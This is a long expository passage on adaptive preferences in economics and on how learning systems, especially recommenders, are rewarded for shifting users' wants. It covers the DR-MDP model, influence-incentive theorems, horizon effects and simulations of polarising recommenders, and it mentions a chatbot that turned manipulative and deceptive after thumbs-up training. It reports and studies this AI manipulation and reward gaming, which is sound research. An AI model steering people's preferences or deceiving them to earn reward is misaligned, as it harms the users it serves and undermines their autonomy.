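Berlin's account of Kant lends support to the critic's other two claims. If people's ends matter because people have freely chosen them, then lying to people, or shaping them against their will to suit someone else's plan, treats them as less than human. But Berlin applies this just as firmly to a benevolent reformer who wants only to make people happy. He thinks it is wrong to override people's own purposes, even when the reformer makes no profit from it.

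A firm can also make money without overriding anyone's purposes. An employee might know what the firm is saving, be free to refuse the course without penalty, and have wanted for years to worry less about money. She would then be using the course for her own ends, and the firm's profit wouldn't make her a victim, just as a yoga teacher's fee doesn't make a student one. She may still deserve the raise. If the firm is strong enough to refuse it and says so openly, she can complain of exploitation, which is different from manipulation.

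So the critic's argument fails as it stands, though the saving gives the firm a motive to exaggerate how hopeless the pay claim is. The staff would be unwise to take the firm's word for what it can afford, and even an honest trainer can't tell them what it can afford without seeing the accounts. The firm could remove much of the suspicion by settling the pay claim first and offering the course afterwards, when it can't replace a raise.

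## Economic models of wants that adjust to supply

A firm that teaches its staff to want less also changes the evidence an economist would use to judge how well it treats them. Welfare economics compares policies and markets by how well they satisfy people's own preferences, so economists don't have to decide which goods are worth wanting. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, points out that if the economy also changes those preferences, making this comparison is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

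In the version of the music example where a concert costs 5, an economist would recommend concerts if they used the user's original ratings, but playlists if they used the ratings after persuasion.

Economists have mostly avoided the problem by assuming that preferences never change. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) surveys their reasons. Milton Friedman thought that explaining where wants come from was a job for psychologists. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that apparent changes in taste are really changes in skill. On their view, the music service's user always wanted something like relaxation and has become better at getting it from playlists. Tyler Cowen objected that this explanation is as arbitrary as saying that listening to music changes the taste for music.

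### The dependence effect

Economists used to defend growth by pointing to unsatisfied wants. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) answered that such wants don't justify growth if production creates them. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. Anyone who found him a shirt would deserve applause. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase made them work harder, he might be better off getting rid of some of them than buying more shirts.

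Galbraith argued that production creates wants passively, when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively, through advertising. He compared economists who ignored this to a humanitarian who raises money for hospital beds while the town doctor knocks over pedestrians to keep them full. He also thought that wants created by advertising can't be very urgent, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. His more cautious formal conclusion was that higher production may leave people no better off.

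Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that people learn their wants from others, except perhaps those for food, shelter and sex, but denied that this makes the learned wants unimportant. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature. If wants created by production were unimportant, literature would be worthless.

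Hayek is right that a created want can be worth satisfying. But his example persuades us because we already think literature is good, much as Nussbaum's readers already approve of self-respect when they read about SEWA's videos. Galbraith could agree that novels are valuable and still deny that the desire for them justifies writing them.

Hayek also argued that no producer can determine what people want, because each company's advertising competes with other companies' advertising and with what friends and neighbours do, and the customer still chooses between the offers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could determine wants. The music service in the worked example can determine them, but only because the example has a single supplier and assumes that its persuasion works.

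### Changes nobody regrets

Von Weizsäcker tries to keep people's preferences as the standard while admitting that they change. He considers a person whose preferences depend only on what they themselves have consumed. If they go on consuming the same bundle of goods, their preferences eventually settle. He calls preferences adaptive if they meet this condition for any two bundles x and y:

*If someone who has settled at x prefers y to x, they will still prefer y to x once they have settled at y.*

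The same must hold for someone who finds y at least as good as x. So a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. The condition is broader than sour grapes, since a person whose preferences never change meets it too. It also allows someone to prefer whichever of the two cities they live in.

There is some evidence that people's wants adjust to supply. In a well-known experiment, researchers gave mugs to half of a class, and those students then valued the mugs more than the other students did. Jacobs reports that in data from several countries, people's past consumption affects what they buy now, though some studies found no such effect.

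In a lecture, *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* (2012), von Weizsäcker describes a piano owner with the opposite, "anti-adaptive" tendency, who sells his piano for €500, misses it, and buys it back for €700. A dealer who buys at €550 and sells at €650 would do well out of such a person but not out of an adaptive one:

| | Adaptive owner | Anti-adaptive owner |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the piano while owning it | €700 | €500 |
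| Value of the piano after selling it | €500 | €700 |
| Response to an offer of €550 | Refuses | Sells |
| Response to a chance to buy it back for €650 | Has nothing to buy back | Buys |
| Result | Still has the piano | Has the piano and is €100 poorer |

The anti-adaptive owner preferred each trade when he made it, and the dealer can repeat the same trades with him. To get the adaptive owner to sell the piano and buy it back, the dealer would have to pay him more than €700 for it and then sell it back for less than €500. Von Weizsäcker infers that anti-adaptive preferences would become rare, because traders would soon make their living from people who have them, and those people would learn from their losses.

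Jacobs describes several objections to such arguments. People may remember the earlier trades and refuse to continue, and competition between traders may protect them even if they don't. But in one experiment, people who had lost money this way began to choose more consistently, which gives von Weizsäcker's explanation some support.

A taste for variety seems to be a counterexample, since a person who has eaten meat all week often wants fish. Von Weizsäcker replies that we should measure consumption over periods long enough to include both. This is reasonable for meals, but it gives him some freedom to choose a period that suits his theory.

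### When improvements can't go in a circle

In von Weizsäcker's sense, an improving sequence is a series of bundles in which the person prefers the next bundle once his preferences have adjusted to the current one. The anti-adaptive owner's trades form such a sequence, but they return him to his original bundle with less money. If such trades are possible, an improving sequence doesn't guarantee that the person ends up better off.

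With only two bundles, adaptive preferences rule such circles out. With three, they don't, as von Weizsäcker shows with these rankings:

| Bundle the person has settled at | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

This person never regrets a move, yet goes from A to B to C and back to A. A dealer could charge a small fee for every move, so being adaptive isn't enough to protect someone from exploitation.

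Von Weizsäcker's first theorem therefore needs further assumptions. Very small changes in goods or tastes must not reverse a strict preference, and people must prefer having more of everything. He also restricts how a change in tastes can alter the trade-offs people accept between goods. If there are more than two goods, it must also be possible to replace any two-step improvement with one that takes a more direct route. Under these assumptions, if preferences are adaptive, no improving sequence returns to its starting point.

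The proof is much shorter if we can measure satisfaction on a single scale and people are most satisfied with a bundle once they are used to it. Moving to a bundle they prefer then raises their satisfaction, and getting used to that bundle can't lower it. Their satisfaction rises with every move, so they can't end up where they started.

The second theorem goes in the other direction. It assumes that improving sequences never go in a circle and that what people eventually buy at given prices doesn't depend on their initial tastes. Under these assumptions, a single ranking of bundles stays the same however tastes change, and one bundle ranks above another exactly when an improving sequence leads from the lower to the higher. Preferences are therefore adaptive, and economists again have a fixed standard for comparing bundles.

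In an example adapted from von Weizsäcker's two-good model, a user who is used to *c* concerts and *p* playlists a year judges an offer of *C* concerts and *P* playlists by the sum *c/C* + *p/P*, and prefers lower sums. Leaving things as they are gives 2, so the user accepts any offer that gives less than 2. If two positive fractions add up to less than 2, their product is less than 1, so *C* × *P* is greater than *c* × *p*. The number of concerts multiplied by the number of playlists is the fixed ranking. Because this product rises with every offer the user accepts, no series of accepted offers can return the user to an earlier combination.

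### Who chooses the steps

Suppose the music service now chooses the offers. An avid user gets 100 concerts and 100 playlists a year. The service offers 10% fewer concerts and 13% more playlists. The sum is 1.996, so the user accepts. Once the user has settled, the service offers the same percentage changes again. After seven rounds, the user has 48 concerts and 235 playlists. If the service had offered this at the start, the sum would have been about 2.5 and the user would have refused. The user would now also refuse to return to the original 100 concerts and 100 playlists.

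By the fixed ranking, the result is an improvement, since the product has risen from 10,000 to about 11,300. Seven offers in the other direction, each with 13% more concerts and 10% fewer playlists, would have led to 235 concerts and 48 playlists, which ranks the same. If a concert costs the service 8 and a playlist 1, moving the user toward playlists cuts its costs from 900 to about 620, while moving the user toward concerts raises them to about 1,930. If the service instead removes 1% of the concerts at a time, it can get down to 48 concerts while supplying only 211 playlists.

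The theorems guarantee that a sequence of changes, each of which this user sees as an improvement, can't return to its starting point, but someone else can still choose where the sequence ends. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, even when they know their tastes will change along the way. This assumption compares the service's sequence only with no change, not with one that another supplier or the user might have chosen. It also seems less plausible if the user can see where the sequence will end.

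Von Weizsäcker sees an advantage in people coming to approve of changes they would once have rejected. A market economy lets entrepreneurs launch products that most people would have voted against but are later glad to have. This is a good argument for letting many companies try things, but a weaker one for letting a single company choose every step.

Advertising isn't in the model, because only the user's own consumption changes their tastes. A company can still influence those tastes by setting prices. If playlists fell to a quarter of their former price relative to concerts, this user would at first buy twice as many playlists per concert, and eventually four times as many. Jacobs cites a related result by Robin Hahnel and Michael Albert, in which people adapt their tastes to distorted prices and make the distortion worse.

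### Choosing convenient tastes

People may also change their tastes on purpose. Jacobs describes a model by Ng and Wang in which people learn to like things that are cheap or easy to get, as long as the extra satisfaction is worth the effort of changing. But Ng and Wang judge the change entirely by the new tastes, although most people are somewhat attached to the tastes they already have.

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, include that attachment. In their theory, people choose a "worldview" that determines how they judge their experiences. When considering a new worldview, they think about what they would do if they held it, and rate that by both the new worldview and the current one:

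*score = (1 − λ) × rating by the new worldview + λ × rating by the current worldview*

The number λ is the weight they give to their current worldview. Someone with a low λ has a flexible mindset.

Suppose the user is a concert lover who rates concerts 10 and playlists 4, and could become a home listener who rates playlists 9 and concerts 8. Playlists are free. If a concert ticket costs 5, going to concerts is worth 5. Becoming a home listener means choosing playlists, which scores 9 − 5λ, so the user will change if λ is below 0.8. If a ticket costs 2, concerts are worth 8, and the user will change only if λ is below 0.2. If a ticket costs 7, concerts are worth only 3, so the user has already given them up for playlists and will become a home listener unless λ is exactly 1. The service could therefore change most users' tastes by raising ticket prices, without promoting playlists.

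In their appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove that someone who gives enough weight to their current worldview will keep it if no other worldview would make their present choice more enjoyable. A concert lover who is attached enough to that worldview will keep it while tickets are affordable, because no other worldview would make concerts more enjoyable. But if another worldview makes everything more enjoyable, attachment only slows the change. For any λ below 1, the person moves towards the new worldview through a series of mixed ones and eventually holds it completely. A worldview that makes people delighted with whatever happens would take over in this way, which brings the theory uncomfortably close to Forrester's desire machine.

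They also show that people who wrongly expect each change of worldview to be their last can't return to an earlier one, because each new worldview brings more satisfaction, by its own standard, than the last one did. Here too, the fact that people never return to an earlier worldview doesn't show that the changes were good for them.

### Measuring something other than preferences

An economist could instead stop treating satisfied preferences as the measure of success. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, which Keyun Ruan of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program published in August 2026, recommends this for an economy in which AI can do most intellectual work. Ruan argues that if a system can change how strongly people want something, or whether it seems possible, then their clicks and purchases don't by themselves show that the system benefits them. She is right that satisfying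 an induced preference isn't the same as helping someone flourish, but this doesn't show that the satisfaction is worthless, as Hayek's example of novel readers illustrates.

Ruan proposes to define value as the lasting difference something makes to people's ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Assessors would record who gains and who loses, and the effects on health, finances, relationships and people's ability to refuse or change their minds. Gains elsewhere couldn't compensate for a loss below certain minimum standards, which Ruan calls floors. The more power a system has over people's preferences, the more its operators would have to do to show that users endorse its influence and can reverse it.

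Like Nussbaum's list, this approach works better for Alice's fast food than for the music service's playlists. Judging the playlists would probably depend on the floor that protects people from manipulation, so the assessors would still have to decide whether a month of advertising was manipulative.

The proposal also has no equations and leaves measurement for later work. Von Weizsäcker can derive his ranking from the offers people accept, but Ruan admits that no formula can supply the floors or the weights for different parts of a good life. Hayek accused Galbraith of wanting to force people to spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of, and he would surely have said the same of Ruan's proposal. Ruan answers that the weights need democratic and professional justification and that the people affected should help set them. But if the music service's users help set the weights after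 the advertising has changed what they want, they may well vote to give concerts very little weight.

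## How a learning system comes to be rewarded for changing wants

A recommender chooses what people see and learns from how they react, so it can change their tastes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system trained to maximise clicks gets more of them by making people more predictable than by showing them things they like. The system can then pick items they will click more reliably. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, which would reward a recommender for making its users more extreme.

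Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, start from Russell's remark that the environment such an algorithm learns to modify is the user's mind. They compare this to the observer effect, in which measuring something changes it. Besides gaining from more predictable users, a system can profit from tastes that cost less to supply, as the music service did, and from tastes so strong that people use the service more.

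### Cheaper, stronger and more predictable tastes

One taste can be easier to satisfy than another for reasons other than money. Carroll and colleagues discuss a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a robot helps a person make soup. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, and the person enjoys some deliveries more than others. Someone who enjoys only plates gets one enjoyable delivery per soup, while someone who enjoys only onions gets three. Doing a task also makes the person like it more. On a scale from 0 to 1, each onion they deliver moves their liking for onions halfway to 1, so three onions in a row take it from 0 to 7/8. A robot that maximises the person's reward can therefore block the plates until the person gives up and starts fetching onions. The game doesn't penalise slow cooking, so the delay doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

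Stronger tastes can raise the reward even if they are no easier to satisfy. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* models users whose interest in a kind of content can grow after they see it, as when someone enjoys an article and wants to read more like it. Under mild assumptions, such users never reach a stable point at which recommendations stop changing their tastes. Repeated exposure could keep strengthening a taste unless someone intervenes. Users have limited time, though, so their clicks would eventually stop increasing even if the taste kept growing.

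Predictability can be illustrated with a logit model, which describes people who usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. If one video is worth 1 to a user and another is worth 0, the probability that the user picks the better one is

*exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1)*

where β measures how sensitive the user's choices are to value. The user picks the better video 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 4. A company that earns money only from the better video would get 98 clicks from every 100 choices instead of 73, although the user still ranks the two videos in the same order and neither has become cheaper.

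This works only if the company offers the option the user values more. Suppose its video is worth 0 to the user and going to bed is worth 1. Raising β from 1 to 4 would then cut the video's click rate from 27% to 2%. Predictable users are profitable for a recommender that can either find something they want to click or make them want to click what it shows them.

In the logit model, making the better video four times as valuable has the same effect on choices as making β four times as large. Clicks alone therefore can't show whether someone has become more consistent or come to care more, and Russell's political extremists could be examples of either. A recommender may also promote extreme politics simply because extreme videos get more clicks from people as they already are. Training would then favour those videos even if nobody's views changed.

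### A decision model in which people change

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process, with a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a single reward function *R*. Carroll and colleagues introduced the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), which adds a set Θ of cognitive states the person might be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, so two cognitive states can score the same event differently. The rule *T* now gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state together, so an action can change the person as well as the world.

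In the music example, θ is the user's set of ratings, which persuasion changes.

The model doesn't specify which θ should do the scoring. Under the real-time reward objective, the person scores each step as they are at that step:

*U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)*

The sum runs over the *H* steps of the horizon. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come close to optimizing this objective without anyone choosing it, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time of the click. Carroll and colleagues also compare seven other objectives, which use past, future or hypothetical versions of the person. One could try to avoid choosing among these objectives by treating θ as part of the state and writing a single reward function that depends on it, but the most natural way to do that gives real-time reward again.

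To decide whether a system has influenced someone, we need to know how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare a policy π with an inaction policy π₀, under which the system always does nothing. The policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of their future cognitive states:

*P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)*

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it changes how the person's wants would otherwise have developed. If even one optimal policy leaves that development alone, there is no incentive in this sense, though a system might still learn one of the others. If a listener would have drifted towards jazz anyway, a service that lets this happen doesn't influence them, but one that keeps them listening to pop does.

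Inaction is hard to define for a recommender, because it has to recommend something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A different baseline could change which policies count as influencing users.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system repeatedly chooses between showing conspiracy theories to a man named Bob and leaving him alone. Bob at first scores being left alone at 10 and exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system leaves him alone for one step, he returns to his original state. Taking each step as a day, the real-time totals are:

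| Days counted | Leave Bob alone | Expose Bob every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that adds up scores over one or two days leaves Bob alone, and one that adds them up over three or more exposes him every day. By the original Bob's scores, three days of exposure are worth −300 and three days of peace are worth 30. By the conspiracy theorist's scores, exposure is worth 300 and peace is worth −300. The system's recorded total of 100 for exposure doesn't represent either point of view, because it combines one day's score from the original Bob with two from the conspiracy theorist.

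Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is on the couch with her phone and resents her AI trainer's nudges to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no rule that uses only these numbers can lead to both choices.

Real-time reward favors exposing Bob because he gets far more satisfaction over ten days that way. A defender of it might accept that result and say that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have given exposure a lower score. But a lower score only increases the number of days a system must count before exposing him gives a higher total. If the first exposure scored −500, seven days would be enough. To prevent exposure, Bob's objection would have to grow with the number of days the system counts, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the conspiracy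 theorist could then raise his own scores in reply, and so on without end.

The defence also assumes that scores from different versions of a person are on the same scale. In another of their examples, the person always scores being left alone 5 points higher than being influenced, but influence adds 20 points to every score they give the following day. Three days of being left alone score 5 each, or 15 in total. Influencing the person on the first two days and leaving them alone on the third scores 0, 20 and 25, or 45 in total. The influence is optimal even though the person prefers to be left alone, both before and after it changes them. An app could gain this way by keeping its users so excitable that they rate everything highly.

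### When influence is bound to pay

Carroll and colleagues prove that in a fairly broad class of cases, influence always becomes optimal if the horizon is long enough. The theorem covers a person with two possible cognitive states, who starts in θ₀ and may change to θ₁. It has four conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Nothing happens by chance.
- The person changes only if the system takes a particular action in a particular state, which it is able to reach.
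- Once the person has changed, they can't change back.

Let *s₀* be the starting state and *s₁* the state just after the change, and let *r̄* be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited future. The theorem is then:

*Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0, r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(σ, s₀, θ₀) > ε, where the maximum is over all policies σ that never cause the change. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon H.*

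A learning system that looks far enough ahead will change a person's desires if it can then get more reward per step, on average, than it ever could with the original desires.

The proof compares the policies that never cause the change with one that causes it as soon as possible and then follows π. Reaching the right state and causing the change takes a fixed number of steps, and any reward the system loses during them is also fixed, so the loss doesn't affect the long-run average. After enough steps, the policy that changes the person is ahead by more than ε times the number of steps.

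The original music example meets these conditions if persuasion is permanent. The service earns 8 per period from a persuaded user and at most 3 from an unpersuaded one. Even if persuading a user lost the service 1,000, it would earn more overall by doing so if it counted more than 200 periods. Bob's case doesn't meet the conditions because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the table shows that the incentive still exists.

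The conditions can be met without the person being harmed or objecting. A piano-teaching system would meet them if its pupils came to love the piano and therefore rated their lessons more highly.

Many learning systems count rewards indefinitely but give each step a little less weight than the one before. This can protect people in a way that a long fixed horizon can't. If each day counts for 90% as much as the previous day, leaving Bob alone for ever is worth 100. Exposing him for ever is worth 900 from the second day onwards, plus his negative score for the first exposure. The system would therefore expose him if that score were −500, but not if it were −900.

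### Following the arrows

Researchers can also look for incentives without knowing any of the scores. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) represents a decision as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In a simple diagram of a recommender, one arrow runs from the content it shows to the user's opinions, and another runs from those opinions to the clicks that make up its reward. The recommender may gain from changing the user's opinions because they lie on a path from its decision to its reward.

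The paper calls this a control incentive. A system has a control incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation in which a different decision would change the expected reward purely through its effect on that variable. The paper proves that such an incentive is possible in a diagram exactly when the diagram contains a path from the decision through the variable to the reward.

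Its main example is a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have a control incentive on attendance. Illness also affects the results, but the lecturer's decision doesn't affect illness. An earlier definition, which Everitt had helped to develop, didn't require the decision to have any effect on the variable. By that definition, a chess program always had an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it couldn't bring that about.

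A path shows only that an incentive is possible. The music service has such a path even when concerts are so cheap that its best choice is to leave the user's tastes alone. The proof also covers only a single decision, while a recommender makes many decisions about the same user.

The two definitions treat side effects differently. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system whose only goal is to behave as randomly as possible. If random behaviour changes people, they count that as an influence incentive, because every optimal policy changes people. Carey and colleagues wouldn't find a control incentive, because no arrow leads from people's preferences to the reward. Carey's definition is better for showing what a system gains from influence, and Carroll's is better for predicting whether people will change.

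### How far ahead the system looks

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether shorter horizons make influence less likely. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by showing that the horizon has several separate effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty conversations to wear down someone's resistance, a system trained only on sequences of ten can't learn to do it. A longer horizon also gives the system more time to make up the reward it loses by influencing someone, as it does with Bob from the third day. Both effects are reasons to keep horizons short.

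But a short horizon can leave out the later losses that influence causes. Clickbait is the standard example. Suppose a trusting reader scores clickbait at 5 and ordinary news at 3. After one piece of clickbait, the reader becomes permanently distrustful and scores news at 1 and clickbait at 0. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait because 5 is more than 3. Over ten days its scores add up to 14, whereas ordinary news would have scored 30. Shortening the horizon can't remove this incentive, because one step is already the shortest horizon. It is an influence incentive without a control incentive, since the reader's later distrust has no effect on today's click.

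A system that looks two days ahead does better. Showing news and then clickbait earns 8, while the reverse order earns 6, so a system that stops after two days saves the clickbait for the last day. A system that makes a new two-day plan every morning shows news every day, because each plan puts off the clickbait until the next day.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. They warn that the same change could let a recommender find ways to addict people, which take longer to produce reward.

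As the horizon grows, influence can also become optimal and then stop being optimal, or the reverse. In one constructed example, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, as might happen if a service spent heavily to start a craze that slowly wore off. Influence is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones. An engineer who found no incentive to influence at 5 or 20 steps might wrongly conclude that there was none at 10.

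It can also be difficult to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it chose the one it predicted would lead to the most viewing over the whole session. Suppose engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the sessions that its own recommendations produce. The first version learns which videos tend to precede long sessions. The next version learns from sessions in which the first one chose the videos, so its predictions account for better recommendations later in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning the whole session in advance. They add that real predictions are noisy, that users and videos keep changing, and that companies filter the results. Even so, a company can't show that its recommender is myopic just by pointing out that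 it picks one video at a time.

### Whether the system finds the profitable policy

An incentive doesn't guarantee that training will find a policy that exploits it. In a conference abstract for the DR-MDP paper, Carroll and colleagues wrote that systems built with current techniques will "systematically attempt to shift our future preferences". The abstract in the published proceedings is more cautious and refers to techniques that implicitly reward systems for influence. The theorem supports only the cautious version, because it doesn't cover how systems learn.

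Bob's example shows how a system could miss the profitable policy. Suppose the system can't tell what Bob believes, and exposes him each day with the same probability *p*. Its average daily score in the long run is

*10(1 − p)² − 200p(1 − p) + 100p²*

This average is 10 if the system never exposes him and 100 if it always does. But if it exposes him one day in ten, the average is −8.9. An isolated exposure earns −100, and because it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the quiet day that follows also earns −100. A system that begins with occasional exposures and adjusts *p* a little at a time to raise the average will learn to leave Bob alone. It will learn to expose him every day only if it begins with *p* above about 0.35.

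Bob is less safe if the system can tell what its users believe and some of them are already conspiracy theorists. It can quickly learn from those users that showing conspiracy theorists more conspiracy content earns reward. Converting Bob then loses 100 in reward once and gains 100 on every later day, so the system can discover that conversion raises its total reward without first stumbling on a long run of exposures. Personalisation can therefore make influence easier to learn even when it leaves the incentive unchanged.

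Training sometimes finds harmful policies that earn reward. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes how a safety-trained chatbot, after further training to win users' thumbs-up, behaved harmfully towards some of them.

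## Evidence that recommender systems shift preferences

Clicks and ratings measure what people want only indirectly, so it is hard to tell whether a recommender has changed anyone's tastes. Much of the research from 2019 to 2023 avoided this problem by simulating the users. A simulated user's tastes are numbers in a program, which researchers can read before and after the recommender runs.

The drawback is that researchers have to decide how simulated users change. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), they either borrow a rule from existing theory, such as a model of how people's opinions change when they talk to each other, or try to learn one from data. The early simulations mostly borrowed or invented their rules, so they can show what a recommender would do to people who change in the assumed way, but not whether real people change that way.

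### Drift without planning

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user with a separate interest score for each of 100 items. The recommender shows five items at a time, and the user clicks on an item with probability

*1 / (1 + exp(−μ))*

where μ is the interest score. A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, and a score of 1 gives 73%. Each click moves the score by a small fixed amount, and each time the user ignores the item, the score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

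Suppose the item is jazz and a click adds 0.01, the largest amount the simulation allowed. Each time the system offers jazz, a score of 1 has a 73% chance of rising and a 27% chance of falling, for an average gain of about 0.005. After roughly 160 offers the score reaches 2, and the user then clicks 88% of the time. A score that starts at −1 tends to fall just as fast.

A recommender can change a user's interests without planning to, just by continuing to show what the user likes best at the moment. Jiang and colleagues ran five recommenders for 5,000 rounds, and four of them soon narrowed their choices to the five items that exposure reinforced most. The user's strongest interests narrowed in the same way. The fifth recommender, which chose at random, also changed the user's interests, but much more slowly. A recommender given the user's exact interests changed them faster than those that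 had to learn from clicks, so in this model better predictions lead to faster drift.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that interest in an endlessly repeated item will eventually pass any limit, high or low. Roughly speaking, the proof requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is high and of falling when it is low. A score that moved up or down on a coin toss would also eventually pass any limit, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. To prove that interest goes to an extreme and stays there, they have to assume that exposure makes strong likes and dislikes stronger on average.

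People may not react like that. In the simplest version of the model, each showing changes a score from μ to (1 + *k*)μ + *b*. If *k* is 0.1 and *b* is 0, a score of 1 passes 100 after 49 showings. If *k* is −0.1 and *b* is 0.2, every score moves towards 2, however often the system shows the item. A listener who tires of a song with repetition has a negative *k*, so no recommender could drive that listener to an extreme.

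This model also treats items as unrelated, though someone who likes one jazz record will probably like others. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* drops that simplification. Its recommender describes users and items by the same list of features, and uses how well the two descriptions match to predict whether the user will like the item. The paper assumes that users' real tastes are always more extreme than the recommender's estimate. When the recommender predicts a 62% chance that a moderately sensitive user will like something, the real chance is 79%. The recommender corrects its estimate, and the user's tastes become more extreme again. The gap shrinks as opinions harden, falling to half a percentage point at a prediction of 88%.

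Given that assumption, the recommender's picture of the user becomes more extreme with every update, unless the user starts out indifferent to everything. The paper also reports a simulation with a catalogue of 100,000 items, 1% of which represented objectionable content. The recommender showed more and more of this content to users who had some initial leaning towards it. Cutting its share to 0.1% didn't prevent this, because the recommender reached the objectionable content through ordinary items that resembled it.

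### Training that selects for changed users

Training may favour recommenders that change their users if those changes raise the recommenders' scores. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a simulated news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can improve because its predictions get better or because its users become easier to predict. In the simulation, users become more interested in any topic they see at the top of the page. Users who like what they see also return more often, while those who don't gradually leave.

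Ordinary training adjusts the recommender only to improve its current predictions, so it is unlikely to reinforce changing users in ways that make later predictions more accurate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. They used 20 copies and replaced the worst fifth every ten steps. Copies whose users had become more predictable scored better, so they replaced the others. Over 20 trials, with the recommender's goal unchanged, accuracy improved faster than under ordinary training, but the users' interests and the mix of people using the service also changed faster and further.

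The simulated users would have changed under either population-based or ordinary training, because the simulation's rules dictate that exposure changes them. Population-based training increased the change only among recommenders that predicted correctly more than 60% of the time. Below that accuracy, it led to less change than ordinary training did.

Another experiment in the paper shows that making a system myopic may not remove the incentive, because a system trained to count only the current step can still learn to give up reward now for more later. In the experiment, a system plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, so a system that counts only the current round should never cooperate. Krueger and colleagues trained five such systems with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value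 of each action from experience, and three of them kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A system usually repeats its last move, so most of its cooperative rounds followed other cooperative rounds and earned high rewards. Q-learning then credited those rewards to the current move instead of the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it wouldn't benefit from the changes it caused. This worked in the small experiments but not in the news simulation.

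*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* tests a recommender meant to plan ahead. It shows each simulated user 30 political articles, chosen from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns a reward for every click. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. When users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%. The paper based this rule loosely on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

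If the recommender shows the strong-left user only left-wing articles, the expected number of clicks is 12. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to bring the user to the 75% limit. Those eight get 0.8 expected clicks, and the remaining 22 left-wing articles get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Even if it took 16 right-wing articles, polarising this user would still produce more clicks than showing only left-wing articles.

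In training, the recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It used roughly the first quarter of its articles to find out whether the user was left-wing or right-wing, and most of the second quarter to show the opposing side. After that it mainly showed the user's own side. Under the rule, a recommender cannot polarise centrists, and they mostly got what they had liked to begin with. The recommender followed the same strategy with types of user that were not in its training.

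A crude recommender that chose the first ten articles at random, then stuck to whichever source had earned the most clicks per article, collected about as much reward as the trained one. The paper presents this as a reason for more concern, because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a safer one would have done about as well. But ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, so the crude recommender must have polarised its users a little too. In this simulation, systematic polarisation seems to earn only slightly more reward than accidental polarisation.

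### Penalising the shift

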